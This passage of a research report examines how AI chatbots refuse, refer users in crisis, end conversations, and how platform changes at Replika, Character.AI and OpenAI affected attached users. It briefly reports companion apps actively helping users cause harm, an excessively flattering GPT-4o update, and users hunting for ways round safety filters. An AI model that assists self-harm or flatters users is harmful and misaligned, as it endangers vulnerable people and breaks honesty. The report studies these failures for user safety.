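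The simulation is weak evidence about how real users would react. In half the conversations, the simulated users followed instructions to grow angry in the middle and withdraw at the end, which means many of them would have done so whatever the chatbot said. At least one breakdown occurred in 77% of GPT-4o's conversations with these instructions and 64% of those without them, but these figures also include other failures, such as contradictory advice and empty sympathy. Many of the simulated users were justifying misconduct, and someone asking for help might react differently.

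*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models in a situation closer to a crisis. In September 2026, the researchers ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, in which a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. All the chatbots recommended help at first, but they varied widely in how long they persisted. Gemini 3.7 Flash was still recommending it after an average of 9.94 rejections, while Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first.

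Neither extreme looks like good crisis support. A trained layperson would try to find out why someone doesn't want to call, but of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 173 (2%) included a question about what was stopping the user. The chatbots that dropped the subject sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support.

Nepal and colleagues' results also suggest that the sudden cut-off Ni and Yang discuss is no longer how most leading models respond to someone who discloses suicidal thoughts. After the user turned down help, all but the three most persistent chatbots offered to keep talking in at least 82.5% of their replies. But Nepal and colleagues tested the models through the programming interface, and a consumer app may add a separate safety layer that interrupts the chat.

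### Three hard cases

The hypothesis is most plausible for the late refusal to Nora, because she has had five weeks to form a connection and expects a warm reply. But Tang and colleagues argue that users experience a refusal as a rupture because the chatbot's earlier behavior built the relationship. If they are right, a more tactful final message would only partly help Nora. It would also have helped if the chatbot had explained its limits in the first week.

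Ni and Yang's argument seems to underestimate the harm done when a stranger writes in a new chat that he wants to die, and the AI gives him a phone number and ends the chat. The argument predicts little harm because he has no connection to rupture, so its first step doesn't apply. But he may never have told anyone before, and he may have chosen a chatbot because he expected people to turn him away. One professional told Tang and colleagues that someone already hopeless would probably conclude that even the AI didn't want to help.

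The harm may come from having a disclosure rejected, whether or not the person has a relationship with the AI. If so, a refusal could hurt about as much after one message as after five weeks. If the harm depends on attachment instead, the same refusal should hurt more after five weeks.

When someone in danger asks how to harm themselves, the chatbot has to withhold the information even if the refusal hurts them, because supplying it could be fatal. Ni and Yang accept that refusals are necessary and argue only about how a chatbot delivers them. A therapist in Tang and colleagues' study made a similar point about a user who asked where to find methamphetamine. She could see why the AI would disengage, but in her own practice she would have asked what the person was seeking.

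### Refusing a request is different from ending contact

The therapist's question can be asked only if the conversation continues. A chatbot can refuse a single request without ending contact. It can decline to give Nora dangerous information, say so plainly, and ask whether she is safe. If it ends contact, she can't talk to it at all. Much of what Ni and Yang describe, especially the sense of abandonment, seems to come from ending contact.

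Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes a feature that lets these models end a chat only as a last resort, after repeated attempts to redirect an abusive or harmful conversation have failed, or when the user asks. Anthropic told the models not to use it when a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. After Claude ends a chat, the user can immediately start another or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Anthropic introduced the feature mainly out of concern for the possible welfare of its models, so it isn't evidence about what helps people in crisis. It does show that a company can let a model end abusive chats while telling it not to end chats with users who may be in danger.

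Continuing a conversation can still be worse than ending it. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) found that companion apps often listened without judgment when a user expressed suicidal thoughts. But they referred users to crisis help in only 5.4% of tests, compared with 82.9% for general-purpose chatbots, and they sometimes listened attentively while actively helping users cause harm. The evaluation failed any conversation in which the chatbot provided a method of harm even once, regardless of how kind it had been earlier.

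The chatbot could also give in on any further turn, and some models become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. Ni and Yang acknowledge a similar problem with their own remedy, a gradual way of refusing that they call the Compassionate Completion Standard. They want trials to check whether its extra steps prolong high-risk conversations.

The case for stopping is stronger when delusion or violence is involved. If a man's delusion is about the chatbot, each friendly reply may feed it, and the chatbot may help him most by explaining itself once and sending him to other people. If someone is planning to attack a colleague, the colleague's safety matters more than whether the planner feels rejected. Keeping contact open is better only when the chatbot can stick to its limits and the contact isn't itself part of the danger.

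### Separating abruptness from lateness

A trial that compared a sudden ending with a gradual one would have a built-in flaw, because a gradual ending takes longer. Suppose one group gets a hard stop at turn 20 and another gets a transition from turn 20 to turn 25. If the second group does better, the five extra turns of contact might be the reason. The trial therefore needs a third group that has five more turns of ordinary conversation and then a hard stop. Repeating all three much later in the conversation would test the effect of lateness:

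| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate hard stop | Turn 20 | Turn 200 |
| Gradual ending | Turns 20 to 25 | Turns 200 to 205 |
| Ordinary conversation, then hard stop | Turn 25 | Turn 205 |

Within each column, the difference between the last two rows is the effect of abruptness, since both groups talk for the same length of time. If that difference is larger at turn 200, abruptness does more harm after a long relationship, as Ni and Yang would expect. Every group should get the same referral and lose access to the same things. Researchers should assign people to groups before the first message and count those who leave early, because people who reach turn 200 are likely to be more attached than those who don't.

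No ethics board would let researchers ignore a suicidal crisis for 180 turns, so the full design would have to use everyday stress and a harmless limit, such as a chatbot that stops discussing one topic. A narrower trial with people at risk could be acceptable where a hard stop is already normal practice. As soon as the system detected danger, it would randomly give either the usual stop or a gentler one, so nobody would get worse care than before.

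Researchers can easily ask people about distress and shame on the day of a refusal, but measuring whether they later seek help requires a follow-up and many more participants. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* describes a study in which 41.9% of crisis-line callers who were referred to health care followed through, according to interviews about two weeks after the call. If chatbot users followed through at the same rate, a trial would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 42% to 37%. Chatbot users would probably follow through less often, since they haven't called anyone yet. If their rate were 10%, detecting a fall to 8% would take about 3,200 people in each group.

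Recruiting that many people looks feasible, since 7,252 people completed an online self-test during the helpline pilot's ten weeks, and 72% of them scored above the cutoff for severe suicidal thoughts. The trial would also have to record what the chatbot said during the gentler endings, because a group that felt less rejected but received dangerous information more often would not be safer.

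## What happens when a safety change breaks off a long relationship

A refusal affects one conversation, and something in that conversation triggers it. A company can also change its chatbot for everyone at once, by removing a feature, retiring a model or banning an age group. Suppose a regulator complains about Nora's app and the company makes the chatbot more distant overnight. Nothing she wrote triggered the change, and she can't undo it by opening a new chat.

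There is more evidence about these platform-wide changes than about single refusals, because the changes have known dates and the people affected discuss them in public. This evidence only partly applies to single conversations. Most people affected by a platform-wide change are probably in no danger, so they lose something and gain little, whereas an interruption aimed at one person responds to at least some sign that she needs it. She may also be more fragile than the average user, so the same loss could hurt her more. She also goes through it alone, while thousands of users who lose a companion on the same day can console one another or make one another angrier.

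The evidence applies best to account bans, which also end the whole relationship, and less well to cases where a chatbot declines one request and keeps talking. Safety routing falls in between, because OpenAI introduced it across ChatGPT but users encounter it in individual sensitive conversations.

### Thirty disruptions

*Disrupted Companionship* (2026), by Do, Yuan and colleagues, collects 30 cases from February 2023 to May 2026 in which a company changed or ended users' existing relationships with an AI. The cases come from 19 platforms, of which 16 are companion products, including three mental health chatbots and a robot for children. The other three, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Inflection's Pi, are general assistants that some people also use for company.

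Eleven of the changes removed a companion or a whole service. Seven reduced how much people could talk or how much of their history the app kept, and five narrowed what they could talk about. Four replaced or altered the underlying model, two each closed one way of reaching the app, and one removed a feature.

Half of the 30 changes had a safety or regulatory reason, under a broad definition that includes copyright claims against Character.AI's characters, app store policies and a supplier's terms of service. Eleven changes had commercial reasons and five came from ordinary product development, with one change counted twice. The five changes that narrowed the permitted topics, including ChatGPT's safety routing, were all in the safety or regulatory category.

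Do and colleagues then rated each change as high or low on four risks, using only what someone could have known by the time it took effect:

- **Relational discontinuity** (22 rated high): the change removes or substantially restricts something users rely on to keep the relationship going.
- **Population vulnerability** (9): it directly affects a group such as children or people with a health condition.
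- **Communication deficit** (20): the company doesn't adequately explain beforehand what will change, for whom and when.
- **Transition-support deficit** (22): the company offers no practical help, such as a way to export conversations, temporary access to the old model or a farewell interaction.

A change can score high on the first risk even if the companion keeps answering. All five changes that narrowed the permitted topics scored high. An April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering scored low because users still had the same model and could do the same things with it.

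### What changed in users' language

Nineteen of the changes had a clear start date and enough discussion on Reddit to analyze. For these, Do and colleagues gathered about 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 communities devoted to the platforms, covering the 90 days before each change and the 14 days after. They used classifiers to estimate the daily share of messages that expressed anxiety, stress, depression, suicidal thoughts or loneliness. They also used a word list to measure the emotional intensity of the language of grief and how positive or negative it was.

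The method, an interrupted time series, estimates the trend in the daily figures before a change, then checks whether the figures jumped on the start date and whether the trend differed afterward. Reddit communities about movies, mental health and Amazon's Alexa helped account for outside influences, such as a distressing week in the news.

After a change with an average mix of the four risks, the odds of a message expressing anxiety rose by 10.1%, of suicidal thoughts by 11.5% and of stress by 5.8%. These are relative increases, so if 1% of messages had expressed suicidal thoughts before a change, about 1.1% would afterward. Grief language intensified by about a quarter of its usual variation. Depression and loneliness showed no clear average jump. The rise in stress faded at a rate that would erase it in about two weeks.

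The average also hides large differences between changes. This table shows how much bigger the immediate jump was when a change scored high on a risk, holding the other three constant:

| Risk | Expression of | Extra rise in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational discontinuity | Suicidal thoughts | 45.6% | 10% to 91% |
| Relational discontinuity | Loneliness | 35.2% | 3% to 77% |
| Relational discontinuity | Stress | 12.3% | −1% to 28% |
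| Relational discontinuity | Depression | 9.7% | −1% to 21% |
| No transition support | Loneliness | 49.2% | 7% to 108% |
| No transition support | Depression | 7.7% | −3% to 19% |

Half of these intervals include zero, and so does the interval for the average rise in suicidal expression (−1% to 25%). Do and colleagues kept such results because they limited the expected share of effects with the wrong sign to 5%. This is a reasonable way to judge the direction of the effects, but it leaves their sizes very uncertain.

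The 45.6% figure is much larger than the average rise of 11.5%. If the 19 changes had roughly the same mix of risks as the full 30, the estimates imply that suicidal expression did not rise after changes that left the relationship intact. Breaking off relationships seems to matter more than updating the app.

The extra loneliness after changes without transition support shrank by nearly 4% a day and would be gone in ten or eleven days. Poor communication made no clear difference to any immediate jump. Expressions of depression grew by an extra 1.4% a day after poorly communicated changes, which would add up to about 20% in two weeks, but the interval for this estimate also includes zero. Population vulnerability made no clear difference to any outcome, but few of the changes were aimed at vulnerable groups, so this is weak reassurance about children.

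### Three objections to the Reddit evidence

A community's language can change without anyone's mental health getting worse. For example, the share of distressed messages rises when distressed users who rarely post all write on the same day. Some of the rise in "suicidal expression" may also be talk about a chatbot's death, because the classifiers rely on word patterns learned from forums such as r/SuicideWatch, and people who have lost a companion often write that the company killed it. Researchers could check this by reading a sample of the flagged messages.

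Aggrieved users also post more than contented ones, and the way Do and colleagues chose their cases adds to the resulting bias. They included a change only if it cut off access altogether or had provoked a documented negative reaction. The averages therefore leave out changes that users accepted quietly, and a company can't use them to predict how users will react to a typical change.

The changes also differ in many other ways. A company that provides an export tool may also write kinder announcements, have more money or run a less intimate product. Do and colleagues' model separates the four risks from one another but not from other factors like these, and 19 cases are few even for separating four risks. The link between transition support and reduced loneliness is a correlation, but it is plausible that support helps, and support is usually cheap enough to be worth offering on this evidence.

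None of these objections fully explains why suicidal expression rose so much more after changes that broke off relationships. Users protest all sorts of updates, so protest alone should have raised it after other updates too. Death metaphors could explain some of the difference, because people are more likely to use them when they have lost a companion.

### Replika: removal without notice

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika tightened its age checks and, without warning, removed erotic role-play for all users worldwide, including adults. Roughly half of its users were in romantic relationships with their companions. When users tried to start erotic role-play, companions that had previously taken part now answered, "let's change the subject."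 Users didn't know why this had happened or how long it would last, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the removal. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose about sixteenfold, from 4 to 63, but much of that increase came from a rise in total posts, from 93 a day to 374. As a share of all posts, they rose fivefold, from 0.13% to 0.65%. Many users also reacted as customers, with posts that mentioned refunds rising from 3 to 321.

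De Freitas and colleagues also read 100 posts that a classifier had labeled sad. Of these, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, and 60 linked it to changes in the user's Replika. The classifier overcounted, but most of the posts it labeled sad did express sadness about the update. Negative posts did not rise in the same weeks of 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023.

Posts labeled joyful also increased. Many were jokes, workarounds for the filter, or fond memories of the old companion. Such nostalgia might explain why grief language in Do and colleagues' study was, oddly, more positive in tone after the changes that broke relationships.

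On March 24, Replika let users who had joined before February 1 return to the earlier version. To test whether such an offer helps, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Those who imagined that their companion had turned cold scored 50.6 out of 100 for mourning, compared with 8.5 for those told that nothing had changed. An option to go back lowered the score to 39.0 when the companion had turned cold but raised it to 16.2 when nothing had changed, perhaps because people wondered why they would need the option. Imagined grief may differ from real grief, but the direction of these results fits what happened on Reddit.

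The reversal suggests that Replika could have addressed the concern about minors from the start while breaking off far fewer relationships. It could have withheld the feature from new users, who had no relationship to lose, and kept it for existing users who proved they were adults.

### Character.AI: a month's notice and a shrinking limit

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for everyone under 18 by November 25. Several lawsuits had accused the company of endangering children, including one by the mother of a 14-year-old who had taken his own life. The company couldn't exempt existing users, because the teenagers it wanted to protect were the ones who would lose their companions. Teenagers could at first chat for two hours a day, and Fortune (2025) reported that this limit would "ramp down" before the deadline. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that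 the change affected about 10% of 20 million users, or about two million people.

Teenagers would still be able to make videos and stories with the characters, and they could read their earlier chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. Australia's regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, confirms on its page about the app that open-ended chat ended on the announced date.

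This ban was much less abrupt than Replika's removal, since users knew what would happen and when, and had four weeks to get used to talking less. Some were still very distressed. In *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026), Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn call the ban much needed but report that several users described it as "absolute hell."

The Replika and Character.AI cases can't show how much advance notice matters, because they differ in too many other ways. Replika removed one kind of interaction from adults who had paid for it and restored it within two months. Character.AI ended all open-ended conversation for minors, permanently as far as anyone knew. Do and colleagues don't report separate estimates for the two, so we can't say which caused more distress per user, or why.

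Giving notice also has a drawback, because if the chats were dangerous enough to ban, each week of warning left teenagers in them for another week. A ban on a whole age group affects people whose average chance of being in danger is only the base rate. Under the decision rule used earlier for single interventions, that favors a gentle transition for most of them, but it is a poor reason to wait four weeks for the few whose chats already show serious danger.

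### Does a warning help?

In a small experiment for *No Time to Say Goodbye* (2026), Kim, Choi and colleagues had 26 people interact with an AI companion, then ended the interaction either suddenly or after advance notice. People who were warned felt significantly less loss (p = 0.011), and the biggest difference was in sadness. The effect was large, with the warning accounting for about a quarter of the variation in loss that other measured factors left unexplained (partial η² = 0.252).

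The warning appeared to help most among people who had formed a strong one-sided bond with the companion. It reduced their sense of loss by 1.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.81 for the others. If this difference is real, warnings are most effective for the people who most need them. But the two figures together come from at most 26 people, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, because only large differences reach significance. And because participants met the companion in an experiment, their reactions are weak evidence of how people would respond to losing one they had talked to for a year.

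Kim and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Do and colleagues' finding that poor communication made no clear difference to the immediate jump in distress. Part of the reason may be that the Reddit study's model gives each change a single start date, while a change with notice has two important dates, the announcement and the day it takes effect. If the model uses the day the change takes effect, it counts any distress at the announcement as part of the normal period beforehand, and the later jump looks smaller than it should. If it uses the announcement date, the two weeks of follow-up can end before the loss happens, as they would have in Character.AI's case.

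The two studies also measure different things. A warning could make an ending feel less cruel without making anyone less lonely a week later. Do and colleagues also use a yes-or-no rating, which gives very different warnings the same score. The companion app Soulmate gave about a week's notice that it was closing, and they counted this as adequate communication.

GPT-4o looks like a better natural test, because OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT twice. The company withdrew the model without warning when GPT-5 launched in August 2025, then restored it after protests. In February 2026 it retired GPT-4o with about two weeks' notice, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). But by then users had known for six months that they might lose the model, and some had presumably moved on. OpenAI had also begun to route sensitive conversations away from it. Any of these differences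 could explain a calmer response to the second removal.

### Grief, anger and lost choice

Do and colleagues class the August removal as product development, so users' reactions to it are better evidence about losing a companion than about safety measures. *“Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human”* (Lai, 2026) analyzes 1,482 English-language posts on X tagged #keep4o from nine days that August. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to the model and 13% described relying on it for things like work, with some posts doing both. One user, who had named the model Hugh, wrote, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye." Another said of their companion that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui," which suggests that a new model with the same chat history wouldn't have comforted them.

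Many users objected to having no say. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to include claims about users' rights (27.7% versus 14.9%), but they weren't clearly more likely to express grief. Anger at being overruled and grief at losing a companion therefore seem partly separate. If so, letting people choose when to switch might reduce the anger but leave much of the grief.

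The posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of nearly four posts each. People who join a protest hashtag want to be heard, and Lai warns that these users may have exaggerated their grief for effect. The posts show that some people experienced the change as a bereavement, but not how common this was among ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

Accounts from China are similar. Sixth Tone describes a woman who had built a character on the chatbot app Doubao to resemble her ex-boyfriend, with recordings of his voice. She used it to say things she couldn't say to him. She and the character had exchanged more than 35,000 messages when she lost it in a shutdown.

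### How people make sense of an ending

Human relationships often fade for ordinary reasons, such as a move or a new job. A chatbot doesn't move or change jobs, so the relationship usually lasts until the user or the company ends it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) hypothesizes that this lack of natural endpoints could cause harm, as could the risk of a company discontinuing the product.

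Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied how users interpret the disruption or end of a relationship with an AI. They used a language model to search 307,717 Reddit posts for accounts of this, then analyzed about 800 posts by hand. Users often thought of the companion as separate from the company's technology. Those who blamed the company tended to believe that the real companion was still there, held back by the update. Those who thought the companion itself had changed were more likely to look back on the relationship as over.

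People who thought the loss was permanent tended to reflect on it and move on, while those who thought they could reverse it often got stuck trying. One user kept loading old conversations and letters into new chats, watched the companion "glitch, and die again," and called the cycle an addiction.

This complicates the case for letting people go back to the old version. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, the option to restore a companion reduced mourning, but the option was real and the company had stated it plainly. The users who got stuck could only hope that some combination of prompts would bring the old version back. A company should tell users whether it can restore the old version.

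People who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find closure more easily, even when it hurt. One user credited a companion with giving them the confidence to come out as transgender, then left to live that life offline. Another set firm rules against sending "one last message" or looking for a replacement, and relied on other people for support. These users may have coped better because they were ready to leave, so their accounts don't prove that having the choice caused the closure. Someone who has moved on is also less likely to keep posting about the relationship.

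The most worrying accounts for safety interventions come from people who kept their companion but met a filter or a different model whenever the subject became serious. Some described the companion as "trapped behind the Safety Layer," and users who saw it this way typically asked others how to get around the restrictions. If Nora came to think of her chatbot like this, she might read a question about her safety as the company talking over her friend, and start looking for wording that wouldn't trigger such questions.

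## Staged de-escalation

Nora has less reason to word her messages to avoid questions about her safety if those questions are mild, come with an explanation and stop once she has answered. Staged de-escalation aims to do this by starting with a mild step, taking firmer ones if risk rises and easing off when risk falls. Mild actions need much less certainty than severe ones, so the system can do something useful at a 10% chance of danger instead of waiting for 80%.

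### Moving up, moving down and stopping

A staged system needs rules for moving between steps, and the rule for moving up should depend on risk. The failure of a mild step isn't enough reason to escalate. If Nora dismisses a reminder to take a break, she has given almost no evidence that she is in danger. If she answers a question about her safety by naming a date when she plans to harm herself, the system should skip up several steps.

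A system should withdraw an intervention at a lower threshold than the one that triggers it. Suppose it displays a helpline whenever it estimates the danger at above 30%, and its estimates after each of five messages are 28%, 32%, 29%, 31% and 27%. The helpline would appear and vanish twice. Thermostats avoid this flicker by switching on at one temperature and off at another, which engineers call hysteresis. If the helpline stays until the estimate drops below 15%, it would appear after the second message and remain. Some people will see it for longer than they need to, but that does little harm.

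The reason for a lower estimate of danger matters too. If Nora says that her sister has come to stay, the danger has probably fallen. If she only changes the subject, the danger may not have fallen, because a person who has made up her mind may have nothing more to say about it.

The sequence also has to end, with a return to ordinary conversation, a handover to another person or the system ending contact. Without a stopping rule, a chatbot could ask Nora about suicide every evening for months because of one worrying message.

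The table lists the main options, roughly from mildest to firmest. People will disagree about the order. For example, some would mind a change of model more than being given a helpline number.

| Intervention | What sets it off | What Nora sees |
|---|---|---|
| Break reminder | Time spent in one session | A suggestion to pause, which she can dismiss |
| On-screen risk notice | A reply that a monitor judges risky | A colored label under the reply |
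| Check-in question | A small chance of danger | "You've given away a lot lately. How have you been?" |
| Partial answer | A request that includes dangerous details | Help with the safe part |
| Safety routing | A sensitive or distressed message | A reply from another model, perhaps in a different tone |
| Crisis referral | Signs of suicidal thoughts | A helpline, with the chat still open |
| Trusted contact or parent notified | A serious concern about self-harm | A warning that the company may tell someone |
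| Ending the conversation | Persistent abuse, or a request to stop | A closed chat |

### Triggers based on time

ChatGPT's break reminder grew out of research on heavy users. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* describes a study by OpenAI and MIT researchers, who surveyed more than 4,000 users and had 981 people use the chatbot daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. OpenAI's safety researchers suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The company set the idea aside until it learned, months later, how badly some users had been affected.

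The finding doesn't show that long sessions cause harm, since people who are already lonely or distressed may talk to a chatbot more. If distress leads to the long sessions, a break interrupts the session without addressing the distress.

California and New York both require timed notices by law, but the required content differs. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires the three-hour reminder for known minors, while the New York State Legislature's *Section 1702* (2025) covers users of any age. New York requires a notice at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours after that. The notice has to state only that the user isn't communicating with a human. An adult in New York who talked to a companion for nine hours would therefore get at least four notices, none of which would have to suggest stopping.

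California has since replaced its three-hour reminder for minors with stricter time limits. The California Legislature (2026) passed the change as SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. From July 2027, operators must by default limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits.

Alongside the timers, both states impose duties that depend on risk. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service.

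| Law | Timed duty | Duty based on risk |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Known minors: a reminder to take a break, and that the chatbot isn't human, at least every three hours | All users: referral to a crisis service after they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| New York | All users: a notice that they aren't talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours | All users: reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and referral |
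| California, Adam's Law | Children: default limits of one hour a session and two hours a day | Children: crisis referral, with a further step if the threat is credible and imminent |

Timers work without anyone reading the user's messages, and they can help when the messages show no distress. OpenAI gave the example of a user who hasn't slept for two nights and enthusiastically says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. The company admitted that ChatGPT might miss the danger and reinforce the belief by exploring it with curiosity. A session that has run through the night is useful evidence in such a case, so a system could use session length to estimate risk as well as to trigger a reminder.

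A timer can also go off at a terrible moment. Suppose Nora writes that she doesn't want to live, and a minute later the app suggests that she take a break. She could easily read that as a reply. The system can hold back break reminders whenever a risk-based step is under way. Adam's Law creates a harder problem, because its provision on time limits has no exception for a child who is disclosing something when the hour runs out. The act separately requires timely support within the service, so an operator could close the ordinary chat and keep a crisis line on the screen.

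Lawmakers have also begun to regulate how companion chatbots behave. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that from January 2027 New York will ban companion chatbots from suggesting to children that the chatbot has emotions or an actual relationship with them, and from sending messages that encourage secrecy. These rules apply from the first message, without a trigger, so they may prevent some of the attachment that makes later interventions painful.

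### Notices on the screen

An on-screen notice can warn the user without changing the conversation. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) describes one built as a browser extension for ChatGPT and Claude. After each reply, a language model, by default from a different company than the chatbot, reviews the exchange. A small label then appears under the reply, green for no problem, yellow for low risk and red for high risk. The user can click it for an explanation or ignore it.

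The researchers recruited 45 people who used chatbots for at least an hour a day. The extension recorded its warnings without showing them for a week, then showed them for a second week. Afterward, 44 of the 45 agreed that the extension had made them more aware of potential harms, and 43 found it useful.

Their behavior changed much less. In the first week, participants questioned or checked 8.7% of the flagged replies they responded to. The share was 10.8% when they could see the warnings, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.321). They even reported seeking alternative viewpoints less often in the second week, possibly because they took a missing warning as approval. One participant felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged." This side effect would be serious in a crisis, because people would be reassured when the detector missed a problem.

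Users rated warnings as helpful about 80% of the time when they concerned overconfidence or relying on a chatbot for health or legal advice, but 42% of the time when they concerned a chatbot presenting itself as humanlike. People may dislike that last warning even more when it is about a companion rather than an assistant, although it is the warning most relevant to attachment.

The study had no separate control group, and participants could earn up to $40 extra for rating the warnings, so they probably gave the warnings more attention than most people would. Only one of more than 1,000 conversations was mainly about mental health. The results suggest that warnings can inform people who are calm, but are weak evidence about people in crisis.

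### What a question can find out

A check-in question offers support, but it also works as a test. Suppose the estimated chance that Nora is in danger is 10%. Suppose also that half of the people in danger would admit it when asked, and that 2% of those who aren't would give an answer that sounds like an admission. These numbers are invented. If Nora's answer sounds like an admission, the estimate rises to 74%:

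0.10 × 0.5 / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 0.74

If she says she's fine, it falls to about 5%. Her answer to one question turns an uncertain case into either a strong or a fairly weak reason to act.

In this example, a denial only halves the risk, because half of the people in danger would deny it. The system shouldn't treat the matter as closed, but asking again immediately would add little, since Nora would probably repeat her answer. It makes more sense for the system to wait for new evidence, such as the message about the cat, and then explain why it is raising the subject again.

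The wording of a question affects how much the answer reveals. "How have you been?" is easy to ask, but the user can easily deflect it. A direct question about suicide is more informative, and crisis line workers ask it routinely, but it would seem strange if the user had only mentioned a secondhand guitar. A staged system can therefore start with the general question and ask the direct one if the answer is worrying.

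### Partial answers and safety routing

A partial answer gives the safe part of what someone asked for and leaves out the dangerous detail. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this with a method it calls safe completions. If a man furious with a colleague asks for help with a complaint and for the colleague's home address, the chatbot can help with the complaint, withhold the address, and ask why he wanted it.

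OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the figure can't show how much partial answers contributed.

A partial answer can mislead the user if the chatbot doesn't say that it left something out. The woman in Tang and colleagues' interviews who preferred blunt refusals wanted to know what was happening, and a short statement that something is missing would tell her. The chatbot also has to keep track of what it has already supplied, because several harmless fragments can add up to a dangerous answer.

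When OpenAI announced safety routing in September 2025, it said it was switching models because its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, follow safety guidelines more consistently. Nicholls and colleagues found that a long delusional history made GPT-5.2 Instant safer and GPT-4o more dangerous, which offers some indirect support for switching. Moving such a chat from GPT-4o to a model like GPT-5.2 could therefore help a great deal.

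Users complained that OpenAI was overriding their choice of model, and some felt that the company was keeping their companion from them. The switch to another model comes when users are confiding something, when a change of voice is most noticeable. If the system decides separately for each message, replies could alternate between two voices in one conversation. Separate thresholds for switching and switching back would reduce this. The first reply after a switch could also identify the new model and explain the change, although nobody seems to have tested whether an explanation makes the change easier to accept.

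### Referral, and how long it should last

Most rules on crisis referral cover only the first offer of help, which people often turn down. Nepal and colleagues point out that most people who see a crisis line while searching online about suicide don't call it, and that those with severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help. A staged system should therefore plan for refusals.

The simulated user refused outside help up to ten times, then asked to talk about something else and sent ten lines about medieval history. With eight of the 17 chatbots, a single refusal was enough to end the recommendations of outside help in half or more of the conversations. In 27% of all conversations, the chatbot still recommended it after the tenth refusal. Persistence depended much more on the chatbot than on how serious the disclosure was. On average, chatbots persisted for only 1.26 more rounds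 when the user expressed an intention to act than when the user wished not to wake up.

Severity had a clearer effect on how chatbots responded to the change of subject. They returned to the referral in 53.6% of conversations, and the odds were about ten times as high after a stated intention as after a passive wish to be dead. At that ratio, a chatbot that returned to it 20% of the time after a passive wish would do so about 72% of the time after a stated intention. Chatbots again differed widely, from 1.3% of conversations for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 99.3% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

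Models that kept recommending help did not always check on the person. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most persistent at recommending help, asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject. GPT-5.6 Luna, which was also persistent, asked in 90.7%. While the user was still refusing help, Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply but rarely mentioned outside help again.

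A chatbot that asks about suicide in nine out of ten replies about medieval history sounds unbearable, but some of this persistence may be a sensible reaction to a scripted user who never responded to the questions. A friend who asked someone whether she was safe would worry more if she just kept talking about castles.

The study leaves open how long an intervention should last. Part of the answer is that its components don't have to end together:

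- **Withholding dangerous details** should last longest, because it takes very little from someone who is no longer in danger. It should continue through any change of subject.
- **Checking on the person** should become less frequent but not stop at the first change of subject. If Nora asks to talk about castles, the chatbot can go along with her and ask once more before she leaves.
- **Recommending a helpline** can stop sooner, at least in words. After a refusal, asking what puts her off is more useful than repeating the number. If she is afraid that a call will bring the police, the chatbot can look for a kind of help that worries her less.

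Google's consumer app keeps its crisis panel on the screen for the rest of the conversation, so the offer of help stays open without being repeated. This can free the chatbot to ask what is stopping someone from accepting it. Nepal and colleagues' results don't include features like this.

How long the safety response lasts should also depend on what the person has said. If Nora expressed a passive wish to be dead, a calm conversation and a credible account of what has changed might be enough for the chatbot to return to normal. If she stated a plan, the chatbot should need more before it does so, such as another person being with her or her agreeing to contact someone now. Even then, it should ask again when she next returns.

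In all five product lines where Nepal and colleagues compared two versions, the newer one stopped recommending help sooner, and persistence fell by about half in both OpenAI lines. They couldn't tell why. The change might reflect respect for the user's choice, or an unintended side effect of training.

The current law is unlikely to correct this. From July 2027, California's 2025 act will require operators to report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. A chatbot that repeated the same crisis line number ten times could add ten to the count, while one that asked a good question and persuaded the user to call might add only one.

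### Telling someone else, or ending contact

Notifying a trusted contact or a parent brings in someone who can check on the user in person, but the company can't take the message back. OpenAI's trusted contact feature makes the notice less surprising to users, because adults choose their contact in advance and ChatGPT warns them before it notifies that person.

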